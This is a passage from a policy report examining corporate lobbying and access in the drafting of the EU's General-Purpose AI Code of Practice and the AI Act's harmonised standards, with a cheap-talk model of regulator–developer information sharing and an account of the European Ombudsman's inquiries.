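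Timing probably mattered as much as the number of workshops. The providers had their first one in October 2024, before the drafters had published anything. By the time civil-society groups had theirs, officials told them that only minor changes were possible, according to a participant from the rights organisation ARTICLE 19. In the mediation research, private meetings also worked better at the start than later, but the mediators held them with both sides.

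The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes its spokesperson as saying that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That can't be right, because the Commission's own *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the provider workshops as additional to the meetings open to everybody. The Commission would have done better to defend treating providers differently. One possible defence came from Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, who told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

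In January 2025 Google also complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, but people who can't speak have little influence even when there are many of them.

The missing minutes are a bigger problem than the emojis. Insiders told the campaigners that the AI Office never distributed minutes of the provider workshops, despite promising to. If so, a company could have told the drafters that a safety test was impossible, and a researcher who had run that test would not have known to object.

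Some companies may also have had special access near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz knew the Commission well, having recently retired as a senior official there, but the article is an argument against the companies and does not name its sources. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported a similar complaint from members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act. They said that late changes had removed public-transparency provisions and weakened risk assessment. They also said that most providers had reportedly seen the whole final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

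### The consultancies in the middle

The AI Office also hired three organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the code would cover. Wavestone was helping French firms adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

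Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants didn't write the code, but summarising comments could have given them influence over it. The thirteen part-time drafters had several hundred submissions to get through in a few weeks, so they would have depended on good summaries, and a summary can make an objection look central or eccentric. Nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic.

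In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the groups accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in the rules and argued that the Commission should have rejected both firms under its own contracting rules. The groups also said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

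The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three continuing inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants. One is about possible gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy use.

### Three provisions from draft to draft

The drafters published each version, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what changed. The outcomes differed for discrimination, copyright and outside testing.

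**Discrimination.** The law firm Latham & Watkins lists six systemic risks in the first draft: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft kept discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess, but added a weaker category of risks "for consideration". Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. The drafters moved it there in the third draft.

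*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the final code specifies four systemic risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and barely mentions fundamental rights in describing them. But an appendix lists risks to fundamental rights among the broader kinds of relevant risk.

The sequence is suspicious, but there are other possible explanations. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, blamed a narrow reading of the law, under which a risk is systemic only if the abilities of the most advanced models cause it. Discrimination would not qualify, because much simpler software can discriminate too. CDT disagreed with this reading, since the Act itself mentions harmful bias, but a drafter could have held it without Google's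 influence. Some of the drafters, including Bengio, were also well known for their concern about extreme risks. Automated AI research also disappeared from the list as a separate item.

The change had practical effects, whatever its cause. Civil-society groups warned in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had chosen to identify. Developers could also withhold all information about other risks from the firms that build on their models.

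The evidence of company influence is stronger on copyright. Under the second draft, developers would do "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the draft's copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their compliance. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, makes the same objection in nearly the same words and proposes deleting two copyright measures.

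The third draft reduced the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. The European Commission described the copyright section as keeping the core measures in a simpler and clearer form, which understates the change. The final version has no separate measure on other people's datasets. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, count five copyright measures in the final version, one fewer than in the third draft.

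But the companies did not get everything they wanted on copyright. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data, and to keep their web crawlers off sites known for piracy. A technology trade association complained that the final provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse for its members. Authors' groups never got into the provider workshops, but they evidently had allies elsewhere. Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians who negotiated the AI Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important copyright protections in the final draft.

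The second draft would have required companies to give external evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to their models. The unsigned lobbying paper called this far beyond current practice and proposed looser alternatives after release, such as rewards for people who report flaws (bug bounties). The final text still commits developers of the riskiest models to independent external evaluations, with exceptions, such as when a developer has tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator. A non-profit representative told the campaigners that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

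The drafters also dropped their plan to attach performance indicators to the commitments. The lobbying paper had criticized one proposed indicator, the percentage of engineering hours a company devotes to a task, because it would lock in current methods. But the drafters had said in December that they were short of time to develop the indicators, so they had a reason to drop them apart from the lobbying.

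None of this shows what effect the workshops had. The papers that the campaigners obtained were ones Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments, which had their own meetings with the drafters. A business federation lobbied the Swedish ministry responsible for AI in the same way, calling copyright the "make or break" chapter. The companies could have done all this without the workshops. Minutes might have shown whether a requested change first came up in a workshop, in a written submission or in a call from a ministry.

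### Signing, refusing and interpreting

Companies also had influence because the Commission wanted their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil-society representative therefore thought officials would concede "enough to get them to sign".

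Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was in a stronger position than it realized. It could give the code general validity without the companies' consent, and companies that wanted to sell in Europe had to obey the Act anyway. Refusing to sign would only mean they had to do more to prove that they complied.

Most of the big developers signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, confirmed that the company would not sign and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

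In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page that officials update, listed 21 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was still not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The page gives no reason why the list has shrunk since 2025, though companies may withdraw at any time.

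Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) treats the signatures as evidence that technology companies will complain about European rules and then mostly comply. That is plausible, but a company may also have found it easy to sign because the drafters had removed what it disliked most. The number of signatures doesn't show which explanation is right. Chatham House also suggested that the AI Office and the drafters publish a report on what they had learned, including which meetings should be open and which closed.

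Companies that have signed the code can now choose to join a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026). Most have joined. Members discuss how to apply the code and may comment on draft guidance, while outsiders contribute only if the taskforce asks them. The AI Office has published the list of members and promised summaries of meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce discussed safety and copyright at its fourth meeting, in July 2026.

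Companies therefore have a privileged place after the drafting too. "Reasonable efforts" can mean a lot or very little, and companies and officials will be the ones who regularly discuss what it means. The AI Office must also review the code at least every two years, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that any updated text will be shared with signatories for their consideration, but mentions nobody else.

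Civil society is represented on a different body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act as a whole. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum could bring up the code, but it does not replace a place in the discussions among signatories.

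### How much can a biased expert tell a regulator?

If the drafters had cancelled the provider workshops, they would have lost whatever they learned there. Nobody can measure that loss directly without minutes, but a standard model from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows what it depends on. Like Farrell and Gibbons's two-audience model, it concerns cheap talk, which means statements nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel's model has only one listener, and it shows how precise the speaker can credibly be.

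Suppose the safety of an AI model is a number *s* between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *s*. The regulator chooses how leniently to treat the model, on the same scale, and wants the leniency to equal *s*. The developer wants it to equal *s* + *b*, where *b* is the extra leniency it wants. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the leniency it wants and the leniency the regulator chooses.

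The developer can't credibly report the exact number. If *b* is 0.05 and the regulator believes whatever it hears, a developer whose model scores 0.60 will report 0.65. A regulator that expects this will subtract 0.05, so the developer will add more, and soon the regulator can't learn anything from the reported number.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low", "medium" or "high", and the regulator responds with the midpoint of the range that the word covers. To exaggerate, the developer would have to jump a whole category, which may bring more leniency than it wants. The statements are credible if a developer exactly on the border between two categories is indifferent between reporting either one.

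For that to be true, the developer's preferred treatment at the border must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the border is at *a*, with a range of width *w* below it and a range of width *v* above it, the midpoints are *a* − *w*/2 and *a* + *v*/2. The point halfway between them is *a* + (*v* − *w*)/4. Setting this equal to the developer's preferred treatment, *a* + *b*, gives *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

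With *b* = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.133. The cut-offs are then 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth range would need a width of *w* + 0.6, and the four could add up to 1 only if *w* were negative, so at most three messages can be credible.

To see how much this helps, compare the regulator's average squared error with and without the conversation. A regulator who hears nothing treats every model as 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With three messages, the figure is the sum of the cubes of the three widths divided by 12:

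(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) / 12 ≈ 0.016

So talking to a slightly biased developer removes about four-fifths of the error. The benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows:

| Bias *b* | Most credible messages | Cut-offs | Expected squared error | Extra error if the regulator excludes the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
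| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 | 0 |

The last column shows how much information the regulator loses through exclusion in this model. Even two messages are possible only if *b* is below 0.25, because two ranges that differ in length by 4*b* have to fit between 0 and 1. At or above that level, unverifiable talk conveys nothing, so the regulator loses no information by cancelling the meeting.

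The ranges are also narrower at the dangerous end, so a developer's admission that its model is dangerous is much more precise than its assurance that the model is safe. When *b* is 0.05, "low" covers only scores below 0.133, while "high" covers everything above 0.467.

Developers' bias surely varies with the subject. A developer would suffer badly if criminals stole its model or used it to make a biological weapon, so on those subjects it wants much the same rules as the regulator. It gains far less from strict copyright rules, which mainly cost it money. If so, the drafters had good reason to discuss security privately with developers, but much less reason to trust their claims about the burden of checking datasets. They could have held provider workshops on security and heard from everyone together on copyright.

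The model implies that if the developer's bias is small, a regulator would do better still by letting the developer decide. The treatment would then always be too lenient by *b*, and with *b* at 0.05 the squared error would be only 0.0025. This supports the discretion that the code leaves to developers, for example in setting their own criteria for acceptable risk, but only if the regulator knows that the bias is small. If *b* is 0.3, letting the developer decide gives a squared error of 0.09, which is worse than ignoring the developer altogether. The model also treats being too lenient and too strict by the same amount as equally bad, which few people would accept for an AI system that could help someone make a weapon.

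It also assumes that the regulator knows the size of the bias and discounts what it hears accordingly. Officials who think a company is more public-spirited than it is will believe too much of what it tells them. In that case, excluding the company has a benefit the table leaves out.

### Why documents change the result

All this applies only to statements the regulator can't check. Suppose the developer has reliable test records showing the value of *s*, and the regulator knows the records exist. The regulator can treat any developer that withholds them as if its model scored 0. Every developer with a score above 0, even one with 0.1, would then rather show its records, so the regulator learns the exact score and its error falls to zero. This works even if *b* is far above 0.25. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed versions of this argument in separate papers in 1981.

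Holding missing records against a developer can fail in practice, because the regulator may not know they exist. A developer may have run ten tests and offer the records of only the best three. A legal power to demand documents helps, especially when there are penalties for incomplete answers, because the developer no longer chooses what to reveal.

The Commission had no such power during the drafters' workshops, but gained it in August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers,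 who could tell it about the seven missing tests. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk.

Under the code, signatories fill in a standard form describing each model, and developers of the riskiest models document how they assess and limit the dangers. The experts who next revise the code could therefore start with what companies have already told the AI Office and use any workshops to ask about the gaps. Private meetings would be less valuable than in 2024, when the drafters had few other sources of information.

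Some claims will remain hard to check. The lobbying paper warned that six-monthly assessments would take safety engineers away from more useful work. No test record can prove or disprove that in advance, though a regulator could ask how many hours the company's last assessment took. The paper also claimed that there was no standard way to track the computing power used in running a model, but an independent engineer could have confirmed or corrected that, so the drafters didn't need a closed workshop to check it.

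### What footnotes can't measure

In the study of 2,664 comments to American agencies mentioned earlier, Tran and colleagues measured something closer to checkable information. They started with 13,698 comments, then removed duplicates, attachments, and any short comments, most of which came from private individuals. They used a language model to find every source cited in the remaining comments.

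Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. The gap was widest with universities and civil-society groups, whose comments contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Civil-society groups cited more of every type of source, from news stories to statutes.

About half the business comments cited something by the same organisation, but other groups did so about as often. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as earlier researchers had found with food companies. Thirty-eight organisations, ten of them businesses, produced 55% of all such citations. However, 64% of the research articles that businesses cited from their own staff had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure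 comes from only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a subject for further study.

They find little sign that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm agencies with technical material. That is a fair conclusion about volume. It also suggests that universities and campaigners can give an agency a better guide to the published evidence than companies can.

But a citation has to refer to something already written down, usually in public. Suppose a developer tells an agency that the developer's own safety filter missed four of the last 200 requests for help with a dangerous virus. That could be the most useful information in the consultation, but it would count as zero citations. A comment with links to ten news stories about AI would count as ten, even though an official could have found them all with a search engine.

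The study can't show whether the businesses were sharing this sort of private knowledge or just making assertions, because the researchers counted sources and did not assess unsourced claims. An agency faces the same difficulty with the developer's sentence about the filter. It can believe the figure, ignore it, or ask for the records of all 200 tests.

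## European AI standards: companies on the drafting committees

Companies can put their own employees on the committee that writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. With the EU's code of practice, they had to persuade the independent experts who wrote it. The code covers general-purpose models, while the standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, grades students or helps to run a power grid, so the companies concerned include makers of medical equipment as well as Microsoft and Google.

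### From request to official citation

Since 1985, EU legislators have often put only the "essential requirements" for a product into law and left the technical details to standards organisations. The law might require toys to be safe, for example, and a standard might set out how to test whether they catch fire. The European Commission described the process for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. A harmonised standard goes through six steps:

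1. The Commission requests it. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It revised the request in 2025.
2. Experts draft the text. CEN and CENELEC have had a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, since June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who try to reach consensus in working groups.
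3. The national bodies invite comments from anyone interested, in what is called a public enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote on the final draft.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the law's requirements and the terms of the request.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

The European Parliament or a national government can still object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

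Commission officials look at the drafts before the fifth step. At the time of the reply, seven officials had observer status in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

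### Why the standards count as rules

Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but once the Commission has cited one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. As with the code of practice, companies that don't follow it must prove compliance another way. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that following the standard can in practice be the only way to prove compliance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them.

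Corporate Europe Observatory, which later criticised the code of practice workshops, reported in its January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in* that companies also assess the compliance of most high-risk systems themselves. The investigation cites two French academics, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights.

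Writing these standards is much more political than writing a test for flammable toys, because the Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", and somebody has to decide what that means. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. Engineers can measure that gap, but they have no technical way to decide whether three percentage points is too much. Anjinho likewise wrote in the letter that the committee's task involves "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

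A committee can also avoid the question by standardising a procedure. It might require companies to take certain steps to find and then reduce bias, without limiting how much may remain. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system.

### Two counts of the same committee

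CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, or whom others described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
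| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European companies had one person each, while Microsoft and IBM had four.

By contrast, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited a questionnaire about the committee's diversity, which a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The Commission's reply does not include the exact percentages or the number of respondents, and the results are on an online platform that requires a login.

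Both counts could be roughly right, partly because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant belongs with the consultancies in the first count but could reasonably tick "independent" in the second. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the group outside industry would have grown to 72 out of 143, a bare majority. This assumes that the survey would have put all 29 "others" outside industry. "Independent" would also fit a lone expert in data protection better than the committee members from Deloitte and Ernst & Young.

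The samples may also differ. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the LinkedIn search missed at least about 50. If there were exactly 200 members, the industry share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing members worked for a company or consultancy, to about 68%, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that people who mention the committee online differ from those who don't, but that seems too confident because consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their expertise.

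The questionnaire could be skewed the other way. A trade unionist chaired the task group that sent it, and people who care about inclusiveness were presumably keener to answer than engineers at a cloud-computing company. Without the response rate, outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership may have changed a little by March, but the difference is more likely due to how the categories were worded or to some members not responding.

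### Who votes and who writes

National standards bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, so even an accurate headcount of the committee would be little help in working out who decides. Each body agrees its position in a committee at home, and a few publish the membership of those committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had more than half the places in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the French places and two of the 89 British ones. The four European organisations with a legal right to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote in JTC 21.

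A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen one company's experts from different countries defend each other's comments.

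Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, so Microsoft couldn't cast three countries' votes as it liked. But a delegate can argue for a position with more or less enthusiasm, and someone with time to head a delegation usually has time to shape the committee's position beforehand.

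An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. Shrishak explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, which favours companies that already have an internal policy to submit.

Because so few people write the drafts, a determined critic can also have a good deal of influence. Civil-society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and an organisation for small businesses leads the one responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small businesses have commercial interests of their own, but little reason to want a standard that only a multinational can afford to follow.

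### An international standard that didn't fit

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already described how an organisation should manage its AI. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big American technology companies pushed hard to use this standard for the Act. Companies that already followed it would then have had little extra to do.

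A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the editor for this subject in JTC 21.

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, while the international standard addresses risks to the organisation. For example, a company might find that correcting a biased hiring program would cost more than the lawsuits it expected, and under an organisational definition of risk it could arguably leave the program alone. The expert feared that companies would trade off human rights against profit in this way.

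JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and rewrite the rest. The argument had delayed work on the subject by more than a year.

Companies evidently could influence the starting point of the discussion, but the other experts and the Commission kept them from deciding the outcome. The next weak provision may be harder to catch. Officials could see that the two definitions of risk didn't match, but they would find it much harder to reject a lenient limit on bias, because the Act contains no number to compare it with. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the correct procedure and meets the law's requirements.

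### The Commission's defence

The European Commission calls industry's role in standard-setting "central" because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the industry, and because companies are the main users of the finished standards.

The first reason is a good one, because excluding developers would deprive the committee of useful knowledge. An engineer at a scanner company knows which events the machine can record and which tests a hospital could repeat. But the committee could get that knowledge by questioning the engineer or asking for comments on a draft, without giving the engineer's employer a part in the drafting or in a country's vote.

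The second reason is weaker. Companies use the standards to show that they comply, but the standards also affect job applicants and hospital patients, hardly any of whom will ever know that JTC 21 exists.

Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would bar AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise. That is a fair objection to copying the conflict rule, but the Commission's expert groups can also include companies that openly declare they represent their own interests. JTC 21 could do the same without losing any engineers.

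The Commission told the Ombudsman that it couldn't disclose who employed the experts because it didn't know. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. CEN and CENELEC also share minutes and working documents only with the organisations that take part. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory material would harm the two bodies' commercial interests, since they sell the standards, and that drafts are not yet part of EU law.

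A draft has no legal effect, but once a standard is part of EU law, the vote is over, and a member of the public who learns then that four people from one company worked on it can only complain. Outsiders can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, but they can't use it to find out which company asked for a clause or what alternatives the committee rejected.

One of the secrecy rules is narrower than critics have suggested. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence applies this only to information that isn't in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent, which makes the rule similar to the Chatham House Rule. Encouraging candour is a good reason for such a rule, but a much weaker reason for hiding who belongs to the committee.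 People seem to read the rule broadly, since one participant from a non-profit thought it forbade even discussing who the members were.

The Commission also pointed to the money it gives other groups. Its average annual grants are:

| Organisation | Represents | Annual EU funding |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
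| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums cover work on all kinds of standards, including those for toys and machinery, not only AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that the grants offset most of the organisations' costs, but that the length and expense of the process still made it hard for them to take part. The union confederation, ETUC, gets the least, although high-risk AI includes software used to hire and manage workers. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, described attending the meetings and gathering everyone's feedback as a full-time job.

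### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had failed to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners, in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that transparency was a key principle of standards organisations, but had denied responsibility for what those organisations produce or how they produce it. Anjinho thought this denial was difficult to reconcile with a 2016 court ruling that requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

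In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor but maintained that the technical content was up to CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho wrote again in April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She thanked the Commission for clarifying how it supervised the work but said important questions about transparency remained. The Court had ruled that the public should have access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, so Anjinho asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require.

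The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions. The public announcement put that request in its headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

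The decision clears the Commission's administration of the process, but it doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that its standards are good. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions to the Commission aren't binding.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any, was concerned about the delay, and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

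The EU then gave companies more time. In June 2026 national governments gave final approval to changes in the AI rules, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the remaining systems have until August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

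The first citation came in October 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk systems, the subject for which companies had proposed ISO/IEC 42001. Standards on other subjects, such as risk management, were still to come.

Postponing the duties was reasonable in one respect, because a small company can't easily comply with a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy if nobody has said how to measure it. But it also set an awkward precedent by showing the companies on the committee that late standards can lead to later duties. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected big companies of delaying the work on purpose. They offered no proof, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that real disagreement can take up a year without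 anyone stalling on purpose. Still, it is unwise to let people write a rule when some of them benefit from delaying it.

### Other ways to write the standards

Limiting each company to one voice in a working group, however many national bodies have appointed its employees, might work better than the most obvious reform, which is to require a balanced committee. The limit would deal directly with the seven people who had one line manager. A quota would need an agreed definition of independence, and the two rival counts show how hard that is to reach. It would also change few votes unless it applied to the national committees, and campaigners can't fill extra seats if they can't pay someone to sit in them.

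Any such rule depends on knowing who employs whom. Experts could declare their employers, and consultants the clients they represent on the committee. Companies would stay, so the committee would lose little expertise, and a public list of members needn't reveal what anyone said. The Commission replied that disclosure might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, but they earn money by selling standards, which they could still do if members' names were public. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies have published the membership of their AI committees and still attract plenty of companies.

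The Commission's request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included different groups, and a future request could demand figures by type of employer. Legislators could go further. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs European standards, and legislators could add a duty to disclose interests to it.

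Disclosure would show that the committee was lopsided but would not correct the imbalance. To do that, the EU could pay more experts to work for the public interest. If only a handful of people write each standard, three or four full-time engineers and discrimination lawyers could make a large difference at a small cost. They would need to join early enough to propose the first draft, and stay for years. One non-profit participant said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. The experts would also need some protection from the Commission, which would be paying them and might dislike their criticism.

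The most drastic option is for the Commission to write the rules itself. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. As adopted in 2024, the Act permits this when standards are late or don't do enough to protect fundamental rights, among other cases. Yeung and Shaw, who write on AI standards, propose that the Commission use common specifications for contested subjects.

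That division of labour makes sense. JTC 21 could work out how to measure the gap between rejected men and rejected women, and the Commission could decide how large a gap is legal. Its officials would have to defend that decision in public, and the European Parliament could question them about it, which it can't do with an anonymous committee.

The main doubt is whether the Commission knows enough to write a specification itself. A dozen officials were able to review the drafts, but writing a specification from nothing is harder than finding faults in someone else's. They would probably have to consult companies, which can get privileged access to the drafters even when they aren't drafting themselves, as happened with the code of practice. A Commission that wanted to please industry could also set a weak limit on its own. The advantage is that the Commission would be clearly responsible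 for the result.

In February 2026 the European Commission said that it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance would help companies that want to comply, but it wouldn't give them the presumption of compliance or put much pressure on the committee. If the Commission instead announced that it would adopt its own specification on any subject where JTC 21 missed a fixed deadline, companies would have a reason to finish on time, because they would rather help write the standard than leave it to officials.

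## Scientific panels on AI that restrict people with industry ties

Companies can put their own employees on the committee that writes the AI Act's technical standards, but the European Commission bars company employees from the scientific panel that helps enforce the Act. The panel is one of three expert bodies that advise governments on advanced AI. The other two are the UN's panel, which accepts company employees who disclose their interests, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which lets companies comment on drafts that independent experts write.

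None of the three makes rules, but their findings can determine whether anyone proposes one. A company that persuades scientists that a danger is unproven may never have to argue about how to regulate it.

| Body | Company employees | Access to unpublished company data |
|---|---|---|
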